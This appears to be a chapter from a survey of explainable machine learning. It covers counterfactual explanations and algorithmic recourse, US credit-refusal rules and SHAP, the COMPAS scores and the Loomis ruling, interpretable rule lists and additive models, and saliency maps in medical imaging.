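Wachter and colleagues also trained a similar network to estimate diabetes risk for women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. They asked what would bring a woman's risk score to 0.5, keeping every value within the range found in the data. One woman's score would be 0.51 if her plasma glucose were 158.3 and her two-hour insulin level 160.5. (The extra 0.01 is probably the gap that the formula leaves.) They compare such statements to a doctor's warning that a body mass index above 40 brings a greater risk of ill health. But a patient can't choose her insulin level the way a student can resit an exam, so the statement is more useful as a description of the model than as advice.

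### A counterfactual "by a different name"

DeepFool, a method for producing adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. Wachter and colleagues called this a counterfactual "by a different name". Both methods start from a real input and search for the nearest point at which the model's answer changes.

Wachter and colleagues took their search technique from research on adversarial attacks. It follows the network's gradient, which that research had shown to be fast even on the largest image networks. But they needed a different way to measure the distance between the original input and the changed one. Most attacks make tiny changes to very many pixels, which suits an attacker who wants nobody to notice. The same search run on a loan application might propose £40 more income, nine more days at the current address and thirty similar adjustments.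 An applicant could learn little from that, so Wachter and colleagues added a distance measure that favours few changes.

Plausibility was harder to add. An altered image seems to fool the network because it lies slightly outside the space of real images, just as a student with a race of −1.0 lies outside the space of real students. Wachter and colleagues concluded that a counterfactual must come from a *possible* world as well as a close one. For tables with three or eight columns, they could mostly achieve this by limiting the values each column may take. They had no equivalent for photographs, and advised against relying on counterfactuals for images until researchers could better describe what real images have in common.

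The algorithm therefore came from research on attacks, while the GDPR accounts for the question it answers and the form of the answer. As a design constraint, the regulation influenced this method more than it influenced LIME or SHAP. Without the need to inform lay readers while protecting a company's secrets, there would have been little reason to adapt an attack to produce a one-sentence explanation.

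### Advice on how to get a different answer

Computer scientists were especially enthusiastic about the third use, changing the outcome. Algorithmic recourse is advice on how a person can get a different decision from a model. In *RecourseBench*, Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026) call such advice prescriptive, unlike explanations that only describe a model, and credit the 2017 paper with pioneering gradient-based search methods.

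Ustun and colleagues asked in 2019 whether a refused applicant could do anything to get approved. A plain counterfactual might tell a 60-year-old that the lender would have approved someone of 45. In their method, the lender first specifies which features a person can change, which can move in only one direction (a person can gain a degree but not lose one) and which are fixed. An exact solver then finds the easiest permitted set of actions that would change the decision. The method works for models that are weighted sums. Because the solver is exact, it can also prove that no permitted action would change the decision, so a lender can check whether some applicants have no route to approval. The 2017 formula can't prove this because its search can miss a change that would work.

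In 2020 Mothilal and colleagues published DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which produces several suggestions at once. Its formula keeps the terms for reaching the target and for distance from the original input, and adds a reward for variety. To measure variety, DiCE fills a square table with 1 / (1 + distance) for every pair of suggestions and computes the table's determinant. The determinant is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 for two identical suggestions and 1 − ½ × ½ = ¾ for two suggestions at a distance of 1 from each other. A loan applicant might then get one suggestion to pay off debts and another to ask for a smaller loan, instead of two that differ by £50 of income.

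The benchmark by Ahmed and colleagues includes 27 methods in six families. One family uses exact solvers, and another uses gradient searches. A third searches a compressed version of the data, learned by another network, so that the results look realistic. A fourth fits a simple model near the applicant, much like LIME, and searches that. A fifth tries altered inputs without using gradients, and the last starts from real people whom the model accepted. Each family has its own weakness. For example, exact solvers slow down sharply on large data sets and deep models, and starting from real cases works badly when there are few similar ones.

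Ahmed and colleagues write that the GDPR, the AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making have increased demand for explanations and further motivated work on recourse. In these later papers, though, the law was mostly a stated motive, and most of the design effort went into problems that earlier methods had left unsolved, such as speed and realism. The 2017 paper's concern with the applicant still had some influence on methods that take into account what a person can change.

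### Who uses it

Companies adopted counterfactuals quickly, according to the University of Oxford's *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Google added them to its What-If Tool, a program for inspecting models, in September 2018, and later to its cloud services. The document also lists IBM, Accenture, the drone insurer Flock, and Vodafone South Africa, which used them in its "Just 4U" payment plans. The university wrote it for a national assessment that rewards research for its influence outside academia, so it had an incentive to present the adoption generously. Its summary also lists Amazon among the companies that took up counterfactuals and tests for bias, but according to its details, Amazon adopted only a fairness measure from a different paper.

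Most of the users it describes are not the people Wachter and colleagues designed the method for. Google's description of the What-If Tool mentions developers, product managers, researchers and students. The broadcaster Sky valued the tool because it let Sky's data scientists build models with confidence. Vodafone's payment plans are probably closest to the original purpose, but the document gives no example of what a customer receives. A refused applicant gains little if counterfactuals stay inside the company. The same software could just as well have come from developers' need to debug models.

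### Objections and replies

Income, savings, age and occupation affect one another, but the formula treats them as independent. Suppose a lender's score is income plus twice savings, both in thousands of pounds, and the lender requires 100. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20 scores 70. If only income may change, the counterfactual is an income of 60. But if the applicant would save a quarter of any extra income, each additional £1,000 adds 1.5 points, and an income of 50 is enough. The formula can also understate the change needed, because someone who changes career for better pay may lose points for having just started a new job.

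Wachter and colleagues anticipated this objection and acknowledged that such dependencies can make counterfactuals a poor guide to future behaviour. They replied that an accurate causal model of, say, pregnancies, age and body mass index is extremely difficult to build, let alone explain to a patient. They also argued that people who contest a decision do not need a causal model, because errors in the data can reasonably be treated as independent. If a clerk mistypes someone's income, for example, their recorded age does not change.

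The point about errors is convincing, but it does not help people who want advice, because whether the advice works depends on the links between features. Chou and colleagues went further in their review, concluding that the major counterfactual algorithms are not grounded in a theory of causes and produce spurious correlations. Researchers are still working on recourse that takes causes into account, for example in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026).

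A second difficulty is that nearly every refusal has many counterfactuals. With ten features, a search could alter 1,023 different combinations, and several may lead to approval. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that any such explanation highlights some features and withholds others. They find these explanations "far more complex and subjective than they appear". A lender could choose a distance measure that penalises changes to postcode more than changes to savings, and applicants would then hear a lot about saving and little about where they live.

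Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one might concern something the person cannot change. This helps applicants, and DiCE generates them automatically. The company still has discretion, because someone has to decide how many counterfactuals to give and what counts as different. Having an outsider check the distance function would limit that discretion more, but the company would have to disclose part of the system to them.

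Advice can also become outdated when a lender retrains its model. An applicant may spend a year raising their income to £45,000, only to find that the new model requires £48,000. Wachter and colleagues mention models that are "artificially frozen" for an individual, so that the old advice still holds. Lenders may be reluctant to do this if they replaced the old model because it misjudged risk. A similar problem arises when two models are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A change that would get an applicant approved under one model may fail under the other. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* appeared in November 2026, so researchers are still working on the problem nine years after the original paper.

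The evidence that counterfactuals help real applicants is thin. Wachter and colleagues call them "easily digestible and practically useful", but they did not test them on anyone. They argue that human working memory holds only around seven items, and that counterfactuals resemble what doctors tell patients. Psychology gives some support. Miller's survey of the research, as summarised by Chou and colleagues, found that people usually want to know why one thing happened *instead of another*, which a counterfactual can tell them. But someone reading a refusal letter usually can't ask follow-up questions, as they could if a friend were explaining the decision.

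Later work has done little to settle the matter. Ahmed and colleagues list proximity, sparsity, robustness and feasibility as common goals of recourse methods. Once somebody has defined what counts as feasible, a computer can score all four without anyone asking applicants whether the advice made sense or was worth following. A method could therefore rank first on these measures even if hardly anyone would carry out its suggestions.

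### Paragraph 62

In paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The passage leaves the Vienna court free to accept other kinds of explanation and doesn't specify how many variations the agency should report. One sentence about the nearest change might be enough, and so might a short table showing how the score changes with each item.

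Some lawyers saw the resemblance. A commentary on cdbf.ch, a Swiss site on banking and financial law, calls information about such variations a good method and refers readers to the 2017 paper. But the resemblance does not prove that the paper influenced the Court. The judgment cites earlier cases and the Working Party's guidelines but no academic work. In September 2024, an Advocate General, who advises the CJEU, delivered an Opinion in the case that lists publications on the meaning of "meaningful information". The list includes Goodman and Flaxman, Selbst and Powles, and the article in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that the right existed, but not the counterfactual paper. The Advocate General also recommended a different kind of explanation, covering the method, the criteria and their weighting, which is closer to a feature attribution.

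The idea may still have reached the judges indirectly. According to the University of Oxford, the Working Party's guidelines list the counterfactual paper as recommended reading, and the Court relies on those guidelines in the paragraphs just before paragraph 62. A simpler explanation is that the judges arrived at the idea through the case itself. The Vienna court had asked whether the agency must disclose how much each input influenced the rating. A judge who wanted to give CK useful information about this, without making the agency hand over its formula, could have independently thought of explaining what would have changed the result. Long before 2017, bank clerks were telling customers that they would have got the loan on a slightly higher salary. The Court deliberates in secret, so the source of paragraph 62 may never be known.

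## Lending and sentencing: reasons required by law and models simple enough to read

In 1976, the US Congress gave refused credit applicants the right to learn the reasons by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. A European court did not confirm such a right until 2025. Under ECOA, a lender that refuses credit, closes an account or declines to raise a credit limit must state its specific reasons in writing or tell the customer how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the detailed rules under the act, recounts this history in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Congress hoped that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that applicants who knew the reasons could improve their credit or correct a mistake. Wachter and colleagues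 proposed almost the same uses for explanations four decades later.

Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender must name every principal factor, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car, though the comment notes that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

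Regulation B specifies how long an explanation should be and how to choose its contents, which the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information" left open. But it gives applicants less protection than the GDPR after a refusal, with no right to a hearing or to human review.

### Points lost on a scorecard

A credit scorecard assigns points to each fact about an applicant and adds them up. FICO, then called Fair, Isaac and Company, was selling scorecards by the late 1950s, before the law required lenders to give reasons for a low total. The official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to find those reasons. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

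Suppose the pass mark is 100 and an applicant scores 75:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Points short | Average of all applicants | Points short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 32 | 12 | 40 | 20 |
| Debt compared with income | 10 | 24 | 14 | 27 | 17 |
| Age of oldest account | 12 | 15 | 3 | 30 | 18 |
| Income | 25 | 20 | −5 | 22 | −3 |
| Time at current address | 8 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
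| Total | 75 | 102 | 27 | 131 | 56 |

The two main reasons are debt and payment record under the first method, and payment record and the age of the oldest account under the second. Both answers are lawful and describe the scorecard correctly. A careful lender using the second method would also list debt, which is only one point behind. The first method is more useful to someone who wants to apply again, because it compares them with people who narrowly qualified for the loan.

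Subtraction works here because each factor adds points independently of the others. Lenders also commonly require the points to move in one direction, so that an extra missed payment never raises a score. Without that rule, a notice might cite an applicant's payment record as a weakness although it was better than most. The need for defensible reasons therefore shapes the model as well as the notice, so Regulation B constrains model design in a way the GDPR did not constrain LIME or SHAP. But Regulation B can't explain the growth of research after 2015, because it had been in place for about forty years by then.

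### SHAP values as reasons

Models such as boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, often predict default better than a scorecard. But their features interact, so no feature has a fixed number of points to subtract. SHAP instead gives each feature a share of the gap between an applicant's score and the average score. For a scorecard with independent factors, these shares exactly match the results of the second method, so the applicant above would get −20 for payment record, −18 for the age of the oldest account and −17 for debt.

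That made SHAP an obvious successor for lenders, and in 2018 Lundberg and colleagues made it practical by publishing a faster version for tree models. Software companies built it into tools that produce "reason codes", the industry's name for the standard phrases in a refusal letter. The official interpretation allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but it is hard to say what similar results would be for a model without separate points per factor. According to regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020), the CFPB acknowledged that its examples dated from 1982 and might not fit newer models. It also listed the accuracy of explanation methods for deep learning as an open question.

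A lender that reads the largest negative SHAP values as the reasons for a denial can miss the main one. Complex models often use many related columns, and SHAP divides their effect among them. If card balances, the number of loans and monthly repayments each lower an applicant's score by 8 points, debt has lowered it by 24. A letter listing the two largest single values would instead name a payment record at −12 and a short credit history at −10. The lender can add up the values for related columns first, but somebody has to decide which columns belong together.

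The way SHAP treats unknown features causes a problem specific to this law. A model might score only income, in a city where income varies by postcode. The average score is 50, and an applicant's income lowers it to 40. Given only the applicant's postcode, the expected score is 44. If SHAP uses these expected scores, adding the postcode lowers the score by 6 points when it comes first and by 0 when it comes after income. SHAP averages the two, so the postcode gets −3 and income gets −7. The postcode would then appear as a reason although the model never used it, and Regulation B allows only factors that the lender scored. Treating the features as independent, as SHAP's quickest approximations do, avoids this but introduces unrealistic combinations of feature values.

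A lender could also exploit those unrealistic combinations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier can discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations point to harmless features. Regulators would struggle to detect this from refusal letters alone.

### US guidance in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB's position on such models has shifted with its leadership. Its 2020 post described the rules as having "built-in flexibility" for AI. The law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) recounts that by 2022 the bureau had added a disclaimer to the post and referred readers to the new Circular 2022-03. The circular stated that a lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence, and that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving accurate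 reasons. A footnote said that methods like SHAP only approximate a model, and that the lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible when the model is hard to interpret.

The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the sample forms for refusals, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court. The act, Regulation B and the official interpretation remain in force, so American lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, but they no longer have the clearest official statement of what that means for black-box models.

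In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists no change to the duty to give reasons. The main change ended the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) describes the test as a tool for weeding out unintended bias. The notices are a poor replacement for it because, as Edwards and Veale had argued about the GDPR, the reasons for a single refusal can't show a pattern across a group.

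Bank supervisors have been similarly cautious about imposing duties. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check whether a model is sound. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that covers generative AI. The title uses the administration's preferred name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), the framework places real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers but creates no new requirements.

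Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group had also called for guaranteed explanations of all adverse credit decisions made with AI. The law already requires these explanations, but the group can fairly complain that supervisors have not told examiners how to check whether they are right.

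From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct inaccuracies (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Unlike a short list of reasons, this would let applicants find wrong entries directly.

### The FICO challenge

The model-explanation challenge that began at the 2017 NIPS symposium used lending data from FICO. According to its abstract, *Interpretable Machine Learning* would offer "new benchmarks for motivating the development of interpretable learning algorithms". Entrants received about 10,500 anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines, which are secured on the borrower's house. Each application had 23 features, mostly from credit reports, such as the share of available credit in use. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two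 years and explain their predictions. For many features, FICO also stated whether a higher value should raise or lower the risk, as in a scorecard.

In a 2019 article with Joanna Radin, Cynthia Rudin of Duke University recalled that the competition's organisers had expected entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team found that it didn't need a black box. The team sorted the features into ten groups, built a small model for each, and added up the results. The accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best black box the team could train. FICO gave the entry a special recognition award. An IBM team won first prize with a model that was also readable, consisting of two short rules about satisfactory accounts, credit in use and an outside estimate of risk. Applicants with fewer satisfactory accounts needed a better risk estimate.

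These results are strong evidence that this task did not need a black box. But both successful teams had advantages that other problems may not offer. Specialists had spent decades refining the features, and one of them, the outside risk estimate, already summarizes many other facts. IBM's rules use that estimate without explaining how it was calculated. A lender that gave it as the reason for a refusal would come close to telling the applicant that their score was too low, which Regulation B does not accept as a reason.

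### COMPAS and the Loomis ruling

American courts also use risk scores, but no equivalent of Regulation B entitles defendants to the main reasons for their scores. The best-known score, COMPAS, estimates the chance that a defendant will offend again. Its developer, formerly called Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret. The questionnaire has 137 items on topics such as criminal record, family and friends, but none on race.

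In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those not re-arrested | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those re-arrested | 28% | 48% |
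| Re-arrested, among those scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied by pointing to the last row, which shows that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

Both sets of figures are correct. Later in 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, proved that an imperfect score that is equally reliable for two groups must produce unequal errors if the groups' re-arrest rates differ. For example, suppose 50 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another will be re-arrested. A score flags 60% of these people in each group, and 60% of everyone it flags is re-arrested. In the first group, it flags 30 people correctly and 20 wrongly, and those 20 are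 40% of the 50 people who will not be re-arrested. In the second group, it flags 18 correctly and 12 wrongly, and those 12 are 17% of the 70 who will not be re-arrested. Publishing the formula would not have settled whether a court should prefer equal reliability or equal error rates.

Secrecy mattered more in a Wisconsin case. Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had linked to a drive-by shooting, pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and the judge mentioned a high COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how it worked. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required future reports to warn judges that the formula was secret and that some studies had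 raised concerns about its treatment of minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

One weakness of the court's argument is that checking the inputs helps only if one can tell which of them matter. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described how a New York parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016 despite his good prison record. Rodríguez found a mistake in his COMPAS questionnaire but couldn't show how much it had raised his score. A rejected applicant for a store card would have learned the main factors in the decision.

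### Rudin's case for glass-box models

Rudin drew a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argued that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with a black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person it concerns can't tell which group they are in. TREPAN's tree for DNA sequences disagreed with its network in more than 10% of cases.

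One of Rudin's examples is ProPublica's analysis, in which reporters fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar ages, records and later arrests. Rudin considers this simple model of a black box misleading, because COMPAS appears to depend on age in a more complicated way than the regression allowed. Rudin and colleagues later found little sign that race mattered once their models handled age properly. Northpointe could have settled the question by publishing the COMPAS formula.

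Rudin also pointed out that a black box makes it hard to combine its score with facts the score leaves out. A judge who doesn't know whether COMPAS already counts the seriousness of the current charge may count it twice or not at all. Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require anyone selling a black box to report how well a readable model does on the same task.

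To show that such models exist, Rudin cited a rule list that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, had learned from ProPublica's data with an algorithm called CORELS. It predicts re-arrest within two years as follows:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
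4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

On cases held out from training it is right about as often as COMPAS, which gets roughly 65% of ProPublica's cases right. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of cases wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. With 7,000 people and λ = 0.01, an extra rule must prevent at least 70 errors to earn its place. The algorithm discards whole families of lists once it can calculate that none of them could beat the best one found so far. When it finishes, it has therefore proved that no better list exists among the conditions it was given.

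The list's first rule, the easiest to object to, flags every 19-year-old man, even one with no previous arrests. Loomis had complained about COMPAS's use of sex too. A court could read the rule and refuse to apply it. If COMPAS contains a similar rule, a defendant would have difficulty proving it.

### Must accuracy be given up?

Many researchers thought Rudin's proposal would sacrifice too much accuracy. In the 2018 talk *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana said that deep networks and large collections of trees are often the most accurate models, while small trees and rule lists are usually less accurate. Caruana still wanted readable models for high-stakes uses, and had built additive models for hospital patients that narrow this gap. Caruana and Rudin disagreed more about how much accuracy readable models lose than about whether to use them there.

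Rudin replied that the gap mostly disappears when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. Many different models often predict about equally well on such data, and the more there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. The FICO challenge and the rule list fit this argument, as does Dressel and Farid's 2018 finding that a weighted sum of just age and prior convictions was right about 67% of the time on ProPublica's data. Online volunteers who read short descriptions of the defendants did about as well when their votes were pooled.

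But when a two-feature formula, a commercial product and a group of volunteers all reach only about two-thirds accuracy, the likely reason is that re-arrest is hard to predict from the available facts. Added complexity can then improve accuracy only a little, so a tie on this task is weak evidence about tasks where the data contain more to learn. The clearest examples are photographs and speech, where the raw inputs are pixels and sound samples and no short list of rules comes near the accuracy of a deep network. Even small gains in accuracy matter to lenders, since one percentage point on a million applications is 10,000 decisions. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found in a study of American mortgages that tree-based models predicted default somewhat better than a traditional formula.

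Making a model readable does not always help people use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked thousands of online participants to estimate apartment prices using a model. Those who saw a clear model with two features could predict its output better than those who saw a black box, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were not judges or loan officers, but the study gives reason to doubt that a judge who can read a rule list would necessarily catch its errors.

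## Medicine: the pneumonia model, heat maps and tests with clinicians

Medicine's best-known argument for readable models comes from a case in which people caught such a model's mistake, unlike the people in the apartment-price experiment. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. On one of the project's data sets, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.77. The researchers still judged the neural network too risky for real patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

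Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained this decision in 2015, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Another method in the project produced if-then rules, which were less accurate than the network but easy to read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without. The project's physicians considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and get help faster. A model that sent these patients home because of their lower death rate would deny them the care that had lowered it.

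The network had been trained on the same patients, so it had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to fix that, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they were more worried about patterns nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially aggressive treatment, the network might rate them as safe to send home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it has a single weight for asthma, which anyone could change.

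Researchers found the asthma problem by reading a different model trained on the same data and asking physicians about a rule that looked odd, not by looking inside the network.

### An additive model that doctors can edit

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data with a model meant to be both accurate and readable, a generalised additive model with pairwise terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

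Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into points, much as a credit scorecard does. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each fᵢⱼ is a coloured grid that assigns points to a combination of two features. The baseline β₀ makes the average prediction match the observed death rate.

The total is on the log-odds scale, where −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, roughly the average in this data. For an 86-year-old, the age curve adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. Starting from −2.2, a patient with both has a total of about −0.85, and 1 / (1 + e^0.85) gives a risk of 30%.

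Training builds the curves from many small decision trees, so the curves can bend wherever the data require it. It then ranks every pair of features by how much adding that pair would reduce the remaining errors. The 46 features in the pneumonia model form 1,035 pairs, and the model kept 10 of them, for a total of 56 terms.

Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also tried a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The AUC scores were as follows:

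| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

About 11% of the pneumonia patients died, so the test set contained fewer than 500 deaths. Some of the small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance. The table is good evidence that the readable model lost no accuracy, but weaker evidence that it was the most accurate.

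In the new model, the asthma graph slopes down, which means that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A doctor can delete the term, which sets its points to zero for everyone, or redraw the graph so that asthma adds risk. The points in each graph average zero across the training patients, so deleting a term does not push all the predictions up or down.

The other graphs showed similar problems that had not shown up in the rules of the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. The graph for heart rate had an odd flat stretch. Caruana and colleagues found that the data contained no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because hospital staff had entered normal rates as zero.

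Caruana warns against dropping the asthma column before training, because the model could probably recover much of the pattern from related columns, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to spot. It is safer to keep the column, let the model learn the misleading pattern where people can see it, and then edit it. Whether the pattern is an error depends on the use. An insurer forecasting deaths under normal care would want to keep it, because people with asthma who get that care do die less often.

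The hospital-return model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read through, so Caruana and colleagues showed the six that added most to each patient's risk. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. The list looks like a feature attribution, but it shows the actual values the model added up, so it is faithful, though incomplete.

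*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) treats the asthma case as a problem of causes. It points out that if the data had included each patient's level of care, the model might have found that asthma raises the risk. Adding that information would be a better repair than redrawing the graph, which depends on a doctor's guess about the right number of points. But someone first has to suspect that the level of care matters, and the researchers in the 1990s learned this by reading a rule.

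Medicine influenced this method less than the pneumonia example might suggest. Statisticians invented additive models in the 1980s, and Lou, Caruana and colleagues had already published the pairwise version as a general technique in 2013. Medical use mainly affected how the model is presented and corrected. For example, Caruana and colleagues graph even yes-or-no features like asthma, partly because some users are less comfortable with numbers.

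### What doctors will accept

Caruana and colleagues had a specific reason for wanting a readable model. Many later papers gave only the general reason that physicians will not accept a black box, and Lipton argued in 2017 that this is not a sound basis for a field. He said researchers should first find out what exactly physicians reject, what they want instead, and whether any technique could provide it. For example, if people object that a lender's model doesn't know what a loan is, no explanation of a model trained on past cases will satisfy them. Without such answers, the field had "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". Some papers offered an attractive picture as the only proof that a model was interpretable.

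MYCIN's developers surveyed doctors, and the results support the claim that doctors want explanations, but a survey can't show that explanations lead to better treatment.

Lipton was equally critical of the reply that human decisions are opaque too. People who make it still ask others for their reasons, and usually get useful ones. A doctor can explain what a treatment should do and why. A weighted sum is much simpler than a doctor, but it doesn't describe cause and effect.

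The philosopher Alex John London argued for accuracy over explanation in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019. He used the same aspirin example as LeCun in the NIPS debate, but also argued that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a good explanation isn't necessarily safer than one without. The history of heart drugs supports this. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. A trial that stopped early in 1989 found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

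London's argument would not have justified using the pneumonia network. London wanted regulators to limit each system to the task it had been tested on. Testing had shown that the network could predict deaths among patients who received the usual care, but the plan was to use it to decide who would receive that care. Showing that it could do this would have required a trial.

Others think accuracy is too narrow a measure. In the philosophy thesis *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) argues that machine learning is more likely to damage than improve trust, understanding and communication between clinicians and patients. On this view, even a correct prediction can do harm if the doctor can't discuss the reasons for it with the patient. How much harm depends on how often doctors discuss such reasons now, which can't be known from the argument alone.

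### Heat maps on X-rays

Additive models need input variables that mean something to a doctor, which the individual pixels of an X-ray do not. By 2018 deep networks had matched physicians at detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs, according to Ghassemi and colleagues. To show which parts of an image such a network was using, researchers mostly turned to saliency maps, especially a method called Grad-CAM.

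Selvaraju and colleagues had released Grad-CAM in October 2016. The last filtering layer of an image network produces several hundred small grids, each showing where in the picture one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines these grids into one:

heat map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Aᵏ is the k-th grid, and αₖ is the gradient of the disease score with respect to that grid, averaged over its cells. A pattern that raises the score therefore gets a positive weight. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so only regions that count in favour of the disease remain. Software then stretches the result over the original image. In a common type of network the grid has only 7 × 7 cells, so on an X-ray 35 centimetres wide each cell is about 5 centimetres across. The smooth, colourful map can look much more precise than that.

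Grad-CAM became standard largely because it was convenient. It works on a network that is already trained and takes a fraction of a second. Large X-ray collections usually record that a patient has pneumonia but not where it is, and a heat map seems to show the location. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review, also attributes Grad-CAM's frequent use to how easy the maps are to visualise. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 of 127 studies used an explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

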